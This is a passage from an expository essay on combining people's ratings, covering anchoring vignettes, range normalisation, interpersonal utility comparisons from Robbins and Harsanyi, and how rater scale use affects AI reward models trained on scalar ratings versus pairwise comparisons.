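Plan X wins in case 1 and plan Y wins in case 2, although the plans' ratings are the same in both cases. In case 1, Leo uses the whole scale for the vignettes, so his 10-point gap between the plans is a weak preference. In case 2, he rates the two vignettes only 20 points apart, so the same 10-point gap is half the distance between a nuisance and a joy. We can't tell which case we are in from the plan ratings alone.

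However, the result in case 2 could easily change. If Leo had rated the happy gardener 80 instead of 65, his corrected difference would be −0.29 and X would narrowly win. Leo's stretch relative to Kim is 0.2, which is smaller than the typical error in Benjamin and colleagues' estimates from 18 calibration questions. Two vignettes are therefore not enough to settle the choice between these plans.

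Larger groups are easier, because stretches distort an average only if they are related to what people prefer. If dᵢ is person i's true difference between X and Y, the average raw difference is

(average stretch × average d) + covariance of stretch and d

In case 2, the person with the widest scale use is also the only one who prefers X. The covariance is about +0.20, which outweighs the −0.04 from the rest of the formula. A large survey would have the same problem if, for instance, young people used the scale more widely than old people and also tended to prefer X.

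### Giving everyone an equal say

Range normalisation has a serious theoretical defence in Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), which starts from von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. These measure preferences by people's choices between lotteries. If Leo is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of his favourite option and a 30% chance of his least favourite, Y has a utility of 0.7 for him. Relative utilitarianism normalises everyone's utilities in this way, from 0 for their least favourite option to 1 for their favourite, and adds them up.

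Dhillon and Mertens derived this rule from weakened versions of the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved incompatible. Mainly, they removed the part of Arrow's independence condition that stops a ranking from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. Their theorem supports relative utilitarianism only for people who accept its conditions. It also applies to utilities derived from people's preferences between lotteries. Ratings from 0 to 100 can replace those utilities only if each step on the scale represents the same difference in utility, which may not be true.

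The rule's results depend on which options set the ends of each person's range. With only two options, the rule is a majority vote. Suppose Kim, Leo and Mia also consider a third plan, Z, to cover the garden in concrete, and all three rate it 0. Leo's normalised ratings of X and Y become 0.83 and 1, and Mia's become 0.67 and 1, while Kim's are 1 and 0.2. X now beats Y by 2.5 to 2.2. Nobody wants Z, but adding it changes the winner because Leo's and Mia's preference for Y is small compared with their dislike of concrete. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with pointing out in 1951 that this kind of normalisation is sensitive to dominated options such as Z.

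Sometimes an extra option should change the result. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss an example by Pearce in which somebody must choose between x and y for five children. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If we normalise over x and y alone, one extra toy counts as much as a life, so x wins by 4 to 1.

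Suppose we also include possible outcomes in which one of the other children dies instead. Each child's worst outcome is then death. If 1,001 toys are worth 1 to a child and 1,000 toys are worth 0.999, x scores 4 and y scores nearly 5. Peitler and Schlag show that one set of conditions leads to normalising over the available options and another to normalising over all possible options. The example makes a strong case for using all possible options, but somebody then has to decide which options count as possible and find out how people feel about them.

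Normalising over only the available options can also produce circular choices. Suppose one person ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. When the plans are compared two at a time, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by 2 to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show that every method of this kind, not just range normalisation, can produce such cycles if it normalises the ratings again for each set of options.

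They also distinguish three things that somebody who normalises might be claiming:

- The distance between best and worst really is the same for everyone.
- The distances differ, but it would be unfair to let people with extremely strong preferences dominate.
- There is no fact about how the distances compare, but people still need an equitable way to reach a decision.

The claim about equal distances is hard to believe for a short list such as two garden plans, since people care about gardens to different degrees. The claims about fairness are more plausible and have practical support, because with raw sums Kim could gain influence by rating Y 0 instead of 20, whereas range normalisation limits everyone to a difference of 1. But if fairness is the reason for normalising, the total becomes a way of sharing power between people and is no longer an estimate of which plan would do more good.

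Even people who want an equal say for everyone may disagree about the formula. Researchers in computational social choice, who study voting and the division of goods, often rescale each person's utilities so that they add up to 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that this raises the question of why anyone should use normalised utilities when people's real ones aren't normalised. The choice matters in the garden example:

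| Method | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's lowest rating is 0 and highest is 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Each person's ratings add up to 1 | 1.69 | 1.31 |
| Lowest is 0 and highest is 1, with plan Z included | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Rescaling a person's ratings to add up to 1 removes their stretch only if they have no shift. If Leo rated both plans 50 points lower, at 0 and 10, his preference for Y would count eleven times as much as before.

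Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to give everyone the same variance, because range normalisation uses only each person's highest and lowest ratings. They mainly discuss competing moral theories, but the argument also applies to people. Suppose one person rates five of ten options 0 and the other five 1, while another rates one option 0, one option 1 and the remaining eight 0.5. Their ranges are equal, but the first person has more influence over most choices. Equalising their variances would make the second person's range about 2.2 times as wide as the first's, which seems a fairer way to share influence over many choices. With only two options, though, equalising variances also amounts to a majority vote, and like standardising survey answers, it removes real differences between people.

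### What anchors assume when we add

Anchoring uses the same arithmetic as range normalisation but different endpoints. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes relative utilitarianism as setting a "good" option, generally a person's best, to 1 and a "bad" one, generally their worst, to 0. Anchoring replaces each person's own best and worst with two descriptions that are the same for everyone. Adding anchored ratings assumes only that people see the same distance between the two anchors, rather than that they already share a scale, as adding raw ratings does.

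If people see different distances between the vignettes, the correction gives them the wrong weights. Suppose Leo in case 2 uses the scale the same way Kim does, but thinks that the person who finds the garden a nuisance actually quite likes it and that the happy gardener mostly gardens to escape housework. He puts them only 20 points apart because he sees little difference between them. Dividing by 20 would then make a weak preference count as a strong one.

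Some evidence on vignettes gives an idea of how large such errors could be. In the English study by Bago d'Uva and colleagues, people with qualifications saw a larger gap between Mary and Eve than people without qualifications did. The difference was up to a third of the average gap. If anchors for a sum had the same fault, people with qualifications could count for about a quarter less than they should.

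Other faults matter less for adding ratings across people than for comparing individuals. Deaton worried that Americans might judge other people more harshly than themselves. If Kim rates everyone in the vignettes 10 points lower than she would rate herself at the same level, both of her corrected ratings rise by the same amount, so the difference between X and Y stays at 0.8. A double standard affects the choice between X and Y only if it changes the stretch, or if different people rate the two options.

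### From comparable ratings to comparable welfare

Suppose the anchors work perfectly and Kim, Leo and Mia use the scale identically after correction. To conclude that the plan with the higher total does more for their welfare, we still need three premises:

1. Equal steps on the corrected scale are equal amounts of liking for each person.
2. The distance between the two anchors is the same amount of liking for Kim, Leo and Mia.
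3. A person's welfare rises in step with how much they like the plan they get.

People who think welfare also includes health or achievement can reject the third premise. But even someone who thinks welfare is only good feeling needs the second premise, and anchors cannot establish it.

The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but that we could never discover the difference if it were more sensitive to everything in the same ratio (quoted in Narens and Luce, 1983).

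Suppose Leo feels everything twice as strongly as Kim. He learned what "liking" means from his own feelings, so when he reads about the happy gardener, he imagines a feeling twice as strong as the one Kim imagines. If w is the amount Kim would feel in Leo's place, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the amounts she sees in the two vignettes, Leo's corrected rating is

(2w − 2θ₁) / (2θ₂ − 2θ₁) = (w − θ₁) / (θ₂ − θ₁)

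The doubling cancels out, so Leo's corrected rating is the same as if he felt things as Kim does. Strictly speaking, the doubling violates vignette equivalence, because Leo and Kim see different amounts of liking in the same person. But the distance test would not detect the violation if Leo's random errors were also twice as large, since it measures distances relative to those errors. Grey circles would not reveal it either, because they show how Leo uses the number 70, not how much he feels when he gives it.

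Somebody whose feelings all doubled in strength would still prefer the same options and accept the same gambles, so his choices wouldn't reveal the difference any more than his ratings would. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes the general point that choices are not enough to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

### Robbins's case against comparing satisfaction

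The economist Lionel Robbins thought that this put such comparisons outside science. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he criticised a popular argument for redistribution, which was that people value each extra pound less as they get richer, so taking a pound from a rich person and giving it to a poor one increases total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that one person may value each extra pound less, but denied that we can infer anything from this about how much a rich person values a pound compared with a poor person.

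Robbins noted that we can settle a disagreement about whether A prefers bread to something else by asking A or watching what A buys. But suppose A has an income of £1,000, B has £2,000, and each claims to get more satisfaction than the other from an extra pound. Asking them doesn't help, and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins wrote that testing their blood would be a test of blood and not of satisfaction.

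Robbins knew that people make these comparisons all the time, but he thought they rest on conventions, such as the assumption in Western democracies that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. If somebody from another society claimed that members of his caste could feel ten times as much satisfaction as members of a lower one, we could call the claim hateful but couldn't prove it false. Robbins was willing to assume equality for convenience or because of his values, but he wouldn't call it a scientific finding. In a later comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he called the dispute's practical implications very slender.

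Calibration questions partly address his objection, because they can show whether B merely uses bigger numbers than A. But they don't resolve the caste example, because even if members of the two castes used every word and number identically, the man could still insist that his own caste feels ten times as much.

Robbins also argued that even if a policy would increase total satisfaction, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to adopt it. Someone who thinks the worst-off should come first could accept every premise about measurement and still reject the policy with the higher total.

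### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi thought that Robbins and others influenced by logical positivism had greatly exaggerated the difficulty. People differ in what they enjoy, he argued, but these differences have causes, such as genes, education and experience. He wrote the utility that person i gets from situation A as

Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Aᵢ is the resources that person i has in that situation, and Rᵢ lists the personal characteristics that explain how i's utility differs from other people's. V is the psychological laws that turn Aᵢ and Rᵢ into utility. Since Rᵢ contains every source of difference between people, V is the same for everyone. So two people with similar characteristics get similar utility from similar situations, and probably have similar ranges of feeling.

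Nobody knows the form of V, and Harsanyi admitted that we have to rely on rough personal estimates of it and will make significant errors, especially about people from very different cultures. He also thought some comparisons might be impossible, such as how much pleasure other people get from abstract art that we don't enjoy. But a wrong estimate can still be meaningful, and he thought that few moral or political decisions depend on the hardest cases.

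A sceptic can reply that Rᵢ might include a person's overall sensitivity, which no rating or choice reveals. Harsanyi's equation allows for this, but it suggests that a difference in sensitivity would need a cause, and we have no reason to expect a large difference between two people with similar bodies and upbringings. This argument is probabilistic, much like our reasons for thinking that other people feel pain at all. It gives us good reason to doubt that one person's range is a thousand times another's, though little reason to believe that the two are exactly equal.

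Harsanyi's broader theory also assumes that impartial people would agree on whether it is better to be one person in one situation or a different person in a different situation. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, critics have disputed this assumption a good deal.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also defends comparisons between people. He uses Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. Counting these increments would give a unit that doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale, but it would still require assuming that a barely noticeable improvement is worth the same to everybody. If Mia can tell apart twice as many levels of happiness as Leo, she may have twice his range of feeling, or she may just be better at noticing small changes.

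This uncertainty matters more when the totals are close. In case 1, where X wins by 0.8 to 0.3, Leo and Mia would have to feel things more than 2.7 times as strongly as Kim for Y to be the better plan. If the three have similar backgrounds, Harsanyi's argument gives fairly good support for choosing X. In case 2, where Y wins by 1.0 to 0.8, X would be the better plan if Kim felt things more than 1.25 times as strongly as the other two, and neither the anchors nor Harsanyi's argument can rule that out.

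In a large population, differences in sensitivity average out, as differences in stretch do, if they are unrelated to which option people prefer. Ratings can therefore be added across a whole country even if people differ in their range of feeling, as long as those who gain from a policy don't, on average, feel things much more or less strongly than those who lose from it.

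## Ratings and pairwise comparisons in reward learning

Developers of AI systems also combine judgements from many people when they fit a reward model, whose scores then guide a system's training. Differences in how people use the scale affect the reward model if the judgements are scalar ratings, but have little effect if they are pairwise comparisons. But comparisons lose information that training sometimes needs.

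### Fitting a reward model to scalar ratings

A reward model is usually a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score, R(x, y). If raters gave each answer a number, developers can fit the model by regression. Let rᵢ be the rating of answer yᵢ to prompt xᵢ. Training adjusts the network to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ [rᵢ − R(xᵢ, yᵢ)]²

The average rating minimises squared error, so the model learns roughly the average rating that raters gave each kind of answer. That average depends partly on who the raters were.

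Suppose Ana rates all the answers about coding and Ben rates all the answers about medicine, both on a scale from 0 to 10. If w is how much a rater likes an answer, Ana reports w and Ben reports 2 + 0.5w.

| | Coding, rated by Ana | Medicine, rated by Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Poor answer (level 2) | 2 | 3 |
| Good answer (level 8) | 8 | 6 |

Turning a poor answer into a good one raises its rating by 6 points in coding but only 3 in medicine. If training can't improve both, it will favour coding, although the two improvements are equally large. Because Ben spreads his ratings over a wider range of the scale, everything he rates gets more weight in training.

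Assigning answers to raters at random helps. If Ana and Ben each rated a random half of the answers on each topic, the model would learn their average rule, 1 + 0.75w, for both topics, and the differences between them would act as random error. But developers can't do this when only doctors can judge the medical answers.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A pairwise comparison, usually of two answers to the same prompt, produces no number to fit, so developers need a formula that links scores to choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors such as sports teams. For answers A and B to prompt x,

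P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(x, A) − R(x, B)]))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

| A's lead over B | Chance that a rater prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Training adjusts the network so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, and training reduces the total. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

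Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that reward models have far fewer comparisons per item than sports leagues do. One public arena where people compare chatbots has more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, so each chatbot's score rests on thousands of results. A reward model's training data typically include each answer in only one comparison, so the network has to estimate that answer's score from comparisons of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that a network can do this with enough data, if the true reward varies smoothly with the features of the text.

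### Why scale use drops out of a comparison

Suppose three raters see the same two answers, and all three like one at level 6 and the other at level 7. The third rater's reporting function is nonlinear.

| Rater's rule | Rating at level 6 | Rating at level 7 | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: w | 6 | 7 | Second |
| Ben: 2 + 0.5w | 5 | 5.5 | Second |
| Third rater: w²/10 | 3.6 | 4.9 | Second |

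People who value two items the same way but use the rating scale differently can give different ratings and still choose the same item. Suppose a reporting function f turns a person's underlying value w into a rating. If f is strictly increasing, f(w₁) is greater than f(w₂) exactly when w₁ is greater than w₂, so the choice stays the same however f shifts, stretches or curves the scale.

Pairwise comparisons require much weaker assumptions than vignettes do. The rater judges both answers at the same time, so there is no need to assume response consistency or vignette equivalence. Comparisons also avoid rounding. If Ben can rate only in whole numbers, he gives a 5 to answers at levels 6 and 6.8, but he can still say which he prefers.

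The argument works only if raters have to pick one of the two options. If they can also answer "tie", each rater needs a threshold for how much better one option must be before they pick it, and that threshold can differ between people.

Pairwise comparisons don't remove differences in taste. If Ana likes short answers and Ben likes long ones, they will choose differently regardless of how they use rating scales. When developers pool the choices, a strong preference counts no more than a weak one.

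### What a comparison leaves out

A rater who likes the first answer better gives the same response in all of these cases:

| Level of first answer | Level of second answer | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | First |
| 2 | 1 | First |
| 9 | 1 | First |

A rater's choice between two answers doesn't show whether both are good or both are bad. A system can pick the best of several drafts without this information, but needs it to decide whether that draft is good enough to send.

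The choice also doesn't show how much better the first answer is. Bradley–Terry estimates the size of the difference from the noise in people's choices, and so assumes that all raters' choices are equally noisy. Even with identical raters, choices can be a poor guide to how much a difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two pairs of answers. In one pair, the answers differ only in an obvious spelling error. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose correctly in both cases, so Bradley–Terry would treat the two improvements as equally large.

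Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't show how answers to different prompts compare. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the probabilities, because the 5 cancels in each difference. Whether a reward model scores a good recipe above a mediocre tax explanation therefore depends on how the network generalises, because the data contains no direct comparison between them.

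Sun and colleagues suggest asking raters to compare answers to different prompts, and see no inherent advantage in keeping comparisons within one prompt. This would put all the answers in a single order, but it wouldn't always show which of two improvements is larger. Raters may also find it hard to compare a recipe with a tax explanation.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same paintings

A fair test of ratings against pairwise comparisons needs the same people to judge the same things both ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, with 15 experts on Chinese painting. Five experts judged 50 flower-and-bird paintings, five judged 50 landscapes and five judged 50 figure paintings. They rated each painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break,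 they compared 612 pairs from that category on the same five dimensions.

The experts used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation could come from the paintings, because each panel saw a different category, but every category contained a mix of good, medium and poor work. The experts had seen reference paintings for each score and could look at them again at any time, but these few shared examples were evidently not enough to make them use the scale alike.

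Experts agreed with each other more when making comparisons than when giving ratings. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 if there is no agreement among the rankings and 1 if they are identical. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension.

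Shifts and stretches can't explain this gap, because they don't change the order in which an expert ranks the paintings. Coarse categories probably explain part of it. An expert with only five scores for 50 paintings has to give many of them the same score, while comparisons can separate them. When the researchers converted the ratings into implied comparisons of the same 612 pairs, all five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs, against 42.4% for direct comparisons. Implied ties could account for some of that difference. The experts also knew the paintings by the time they made the comparisons, which may have helped them agree.

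Some differences in how experts responded remained with comparisons. Some experts never called a pair a tie, while one did so for 25.7% of pairs. The comparisons took about 108 hours in total, or roughly seven hours per expert, while the ratings took 7 hours, or roughly half an hour per expert.

Zhao and colleagues ended up using both ratings and pairwise comparisons. The comparisons ordered the paintings within each category, but in arbitrary units that the researchers couldn't match across categories. For each category and dimension, they therefore chose three to six paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, and used these to tie the order to the scale from 1 to 5. With these anchors, two ways of calculating the final scores differed by only 0.16 points on average, less than without them.

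The anchors serve a similar purpose to vignettes, but they have an important weakness because each category was rated by a separate panel, with no experts in common. If the landscape experts as a group were stricter than the others, their anchors would be too low, and agreement within the panel wouldn't reveal it.

### Lawyers judging legal work

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for comparisons. They used the AI system Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. 51 practising lawyers judged the answers. For some tasks, a lawyer scored one answer of each quality against a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. For other tasks, the lawyer compared the three answers in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

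| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in which the better answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlations exaggerate the difference somewhat because each task has only three levels, so swapping two neighbouring levels reduces the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The share of pairs gives a better idea of how accurate a single judgement is.

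We can learn little about scale use from these results, because a lawyer who awards points for specific criteria has less room to be generally strict or lenient than one who rates freely. Each lawyer also scored a task's answers at all three quality levels, so strictness alone couldn't change how they ranked the answers. The rubrics seem to have been part of the problem, because answers of different quality got the same number of points on about three-quarters of the criteria.

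The comparisons may also have been less accurate than they look, because picking the longer answer would have been right 99.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons, with the weaker answer replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the original advantage above chance was associated with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting changed nothing else important. The lawyers may have valued the extra analysis in longer answers, or they may have used length as a shortcut. If they used it as a shortcut, training a system with a reward model fitted to their choices would lead it to write longer answers, even though pairwise comparisons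 remove differences in scale use.

### Best-worst scaling and forced choice

The case for comparisons predates their use with chatbots. In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in 1991, people see several items, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices give the order of every pair except the middle two, or five of the six possible pairs. An item's score is the percentage of times people picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

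Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with ratings from −4 to 4. Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. The researchers collected about 64,000 judgements with each method, split them randomly into halves, and compared the rankings from each half. The correlation between the halves was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many judgements.

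The gap was much wider for difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling but only 0.17 with ratings. However, Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted each set of four terms as one judgement, although workers had to read all four and make two choices. They didn't measure this extra effort, so the saving in time is probably smaller than the saving in judgements.

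Workers' own ratings were also inconsistent. When workers rated the same term twice, minutes to days apart, they gave a different number 37% of the time. These changes averaged 1.27 points and became more common as the interval grew. A single correction for each worker wouldn't remove this inconsistency.

Only one of these studies, Chen's *Anchoring vignette* (2022), compared choices directly with vignettes. This master's thesis at the University of Illinois tested both methods on personality questionnaires with three samples from China and the United States. In a forced-choice questionnaire, people choose between statements about themselves instead of rating each one. Chen concluded that forced choice corrected response bias better overall than vignettes did. Vignettes worked better when they described the specific trait being measured, and worse when respondents understood them differently.

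This is only modest support for using comparisons in reward learning, because judging one's own personality is quite different from judging an AI system's answers. Forced choice, like any comparison, also doesn't show absolute levels. Someone who says they are more organised than outgoing could be high on both traits or low on both.

### How uncalibrated scores can beat a ranking

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that under certain conditions, each rater's scores contain useful information beyond their order, even when raters use the scale in completely unknown ways.

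In the simplest case, two reviewers each read a different one of two conference papers, assigned at random. Each reviewer's reporting function can be any strictly increasing function, even one chosen by an adversary who knows which paper is better but can't choose who reads which. Because each reviewer scores only one paper, there are no rankings to use, so a method based on rankings can only guess and will be right half the time.

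Picking the paper with the higher score doesn't always beat guessing. Suppose a strict reviewer would give the worse paper a 1 and the better paper a 2, while a lenient reviewer would give them an 8 and a 9. If each reviewer is randomly assigned one of the papers, the lenient reviewer's paper always gets the higher score, so this method is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case.

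They use a randomised rule instead. Let d be the gap between the two scores. The rule picks the paper with the higher score with probability

[1 + w(d)] / 2

where w is a function that rises with d but stays below 1, such as d / (1 + d). With the strict and lenient reviewers, the rule works as follows.

| | Better paper's score | Worse paper's score | Gap | Chance of picking the better paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
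| Strict reviewer reads the better paper | 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.1% |
| Lenient reviewer reads the better paper | 9 | 1 | 8 | 94.4% |

Both assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 50.8% of the time. It beats guessing because the gap is larger when the better paper has the higher score. The scores are 9 and 1 when the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, and 8 and 2 when the lenient reviewer gets the worse one. The same pattern holds for any two increasing functions for which one assignment gives the worse paper the higher score. If neither assignment does, the better paper always has the higher score, and the rule is right more than half the time under both assignments.

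Wang and Shah extend the result to noisy scores and to many reviewers who each score one of two items. They also extend it to ranking a longer list when each reviewer scores a random pair of items. In that case, their method beats every method that uses only the reviewers' rankings, if all true orders are equally likely.

The advantage can be tiny, as the 50.8% shows, and a rule that protects against arbitrary scale use loses accuracy when scores can be taken at face value. In a simulation where both reviewers reported the papers' true values, picking the higher score was always right, but the randomised rule was right only about 62% of the time. When one reviewer scored everything a full scale-length too high, the randomised rule was right about 54% of the time, and picking the higher score was no better than guessing.

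The theorem also requires each rater's scores to be consistent with their rankings. Wang and Shah had careful work such as peer review in mind. They note that scores may not meet this condition in quick online tasks, where comparing items is often easier and faster than scoring them.

For reward learning, the theorem is a good reason not to discard scores that developers already have, especially for answers that no single rater has seen side by side. It is a weaker reason to collect new scores, because if one rater can read both answers, asking which is better gives the order directly. The theorem also concerns only which item is better, not by how much.

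### Choosing between two versions of a system

Whitfill and Slocum argue that training requires information about how much better one answer is than another, because it involves choosing between whole versions of a system, and a version may improve some answers while making others worse. In their example, version A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units to the developer. Version B has slightly better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall by 99.6 units.

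They prove that no method can always find the best version from comparisons alone. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take two versions that differ on only two prompts. The first version is better on one prompt and the second is better on the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They therefore prefer different versions.
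3. Both developers would make the same choice in every comparison, so their training data would be identical.
4. Any method would therefore pick the same version for both, and one of them would get the version they like less.

The theorem covers only noiseless comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Other comparisons could supply the missing information. A developer could ask which of two improvements matters more, or which version people prefer overall, although Whitfill and Slocum think a rater might need weeks to decide between two versions. The theorem is therefore narrower than their conclusion that comparisons are the wrong kind of data, but it does apply to the comparisons developers usually collect.

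Sun and colleagues seem to disagree, arguing that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is enough when a system writes several answers to one prompt and the reward model picks the best, but not when training improves some answers at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum saw this happen in a training run using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model. Performance, as measured by DPO, improved overall but got worse on 27% of the prompts they tracked.

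Choosing between versions doesn't require all the information that comparisons lose. Whitfill and Slocum show that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt never changes which version is best, so for this purpose it doesn't matter whether both answers to a prompt are good or both are bad. The choice does require that a one-point improvement be worth the same on every prompt.

To get a common unit, they asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Nobody actually paid. If m is the amount a rater names for replacing y with y′, the reward model minimises

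Σ [R(x, y′) − R(x, y) − m]²

Raters said that naming an amount took about 6 to 10% longer than just choosing.

In the most direct test, raters judged two versions that differed on three prompts, then said which version they preferred overall. The researchers trained separately on amounts and on comparisons, and checked whether each result favoured the rater's preferred version. Across 401 cases, training on amounts succeeded 90% of the time and training on comparisons 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

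The gains were less clear when the researchers trained a full chatbot. The chatbot trained on amounts favoured the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, and the one trained on comparisons did so 51.1% of the time. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs for which raters had named larger amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On differences of style, the chatbot trained on amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. We would expect this pattern if training on amounts gave up small improvements for large ones, but most of the differences between the two methods are small.

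Naming an amount brings back part of the scale-use problem, because taking the difference between two answers cancels a rater's shift but not their stretch. A rater who names large sums for everything therefore has more influence on the reward model than one who names small sums. The test with 401 cases couldn't detect this, because it compared each result with the preference of the same rater who had supplied the judgements. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which has the same drawback as standardising survey answers. If Ana judged mostly dangerous medical errors and Ben mostly spelling mistakes, this would make the spelling mistakes count about as much as the medical errors.

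## Correcting rater differences in reward models

Developers who train a reward model on scalar ratings can try to estimate how each rater uses the scale and correct for it. This is harder than in a survey with vignettes, because raters often judge different answers and may disagree about what makes an answer good.

### The ratings in PRISM

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries rate chatbot answers. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which wrote two answers to each new message. This produced 68,371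 ratings, or about 46 per person.

The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from raters so that they wouldn't base later ratings on earlier numbers. The researchers wanted personal views, so they gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Raters also wrote their own prompts, so they mostly rated answers that nobody else saw.

Kirk and colleagues chose ratings partly because they show how strong a preference is, and because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings. They acknowledge that ratings are less comparable between people, but one of their analyses measures how well a model serves a population by its average rating, which requires a one-point difference to mean the same for everyone. They also report how often people would pick each model as their favourite, which doesn't depend on how people use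 the scale. In the American sample, no model would be picked more than 45% of the time.

### Fitting a line for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a single-author workshop paper, uses the PRISM ratings to estimate how each person's ratings relate to a shared reward model. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. "Empirical Bayes" means that the method uses the whole group to estimate how much raters really differ, and "shrinkage" means that it pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. It works as follows:

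1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences. It gives each answer a score, R.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line, rating = β + αR. The offset, β, shows how high the person's ratings sit, and the slope, α, shows how much they rise when the score rises by 1.
3. Estimate how much the true offsets and slopes vary between raters. This is the variance of the fitted values minus the part that random error would produce.
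4. Pull each rater's offset and slope towards the average, by more if the person gave fewer ratings.

For the offset, the last step uses the formula

shrunk offset = ω × own offset + (1 − ω) × average offset, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of raters' true offsets, and V is the error variance of this rater's estimated offset. In PRISM, τ² is 115.7, so true offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Individual ratings scatter around the shared line with a standard deviation of 23.5, so V is about 23.5² / n for a rater with n ratings.

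Suppose the average offset is 60 and one rater's own estimate is 80. If that rater gave 6 ratings, V is 552 / 6 = 92, and ω is 115.7 / (115.7 + 92) = 0.56. The shrunk offset is 0.56 × 80 + 0.44 × 60, or about 71. The table repeats the calculation for a rater with an average number of ratings and for the most active rater in PRISM.

| Ratings given | Weight on own estimate (ω) | Shrunk offset |
|---|---|---|
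| 6 | 0.56 | 71 |
| 46 | 0.91 | 78 |
| 144 | 0.97 | 79 |

Slopes shrink in the same way, but their weight also depends on how much the scores of the rated answers vary. If a rater saw only answers with similar scores, their ratings provide little information about their slope, however many answers they rated.

### How much better the predictions get

Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters by repeatedly hiding a fifth of their ratings and predicting them from the rest. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) on a scale from 0 to 100.

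| Method | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model without adjustment | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A line for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| A line for each rater, with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 |

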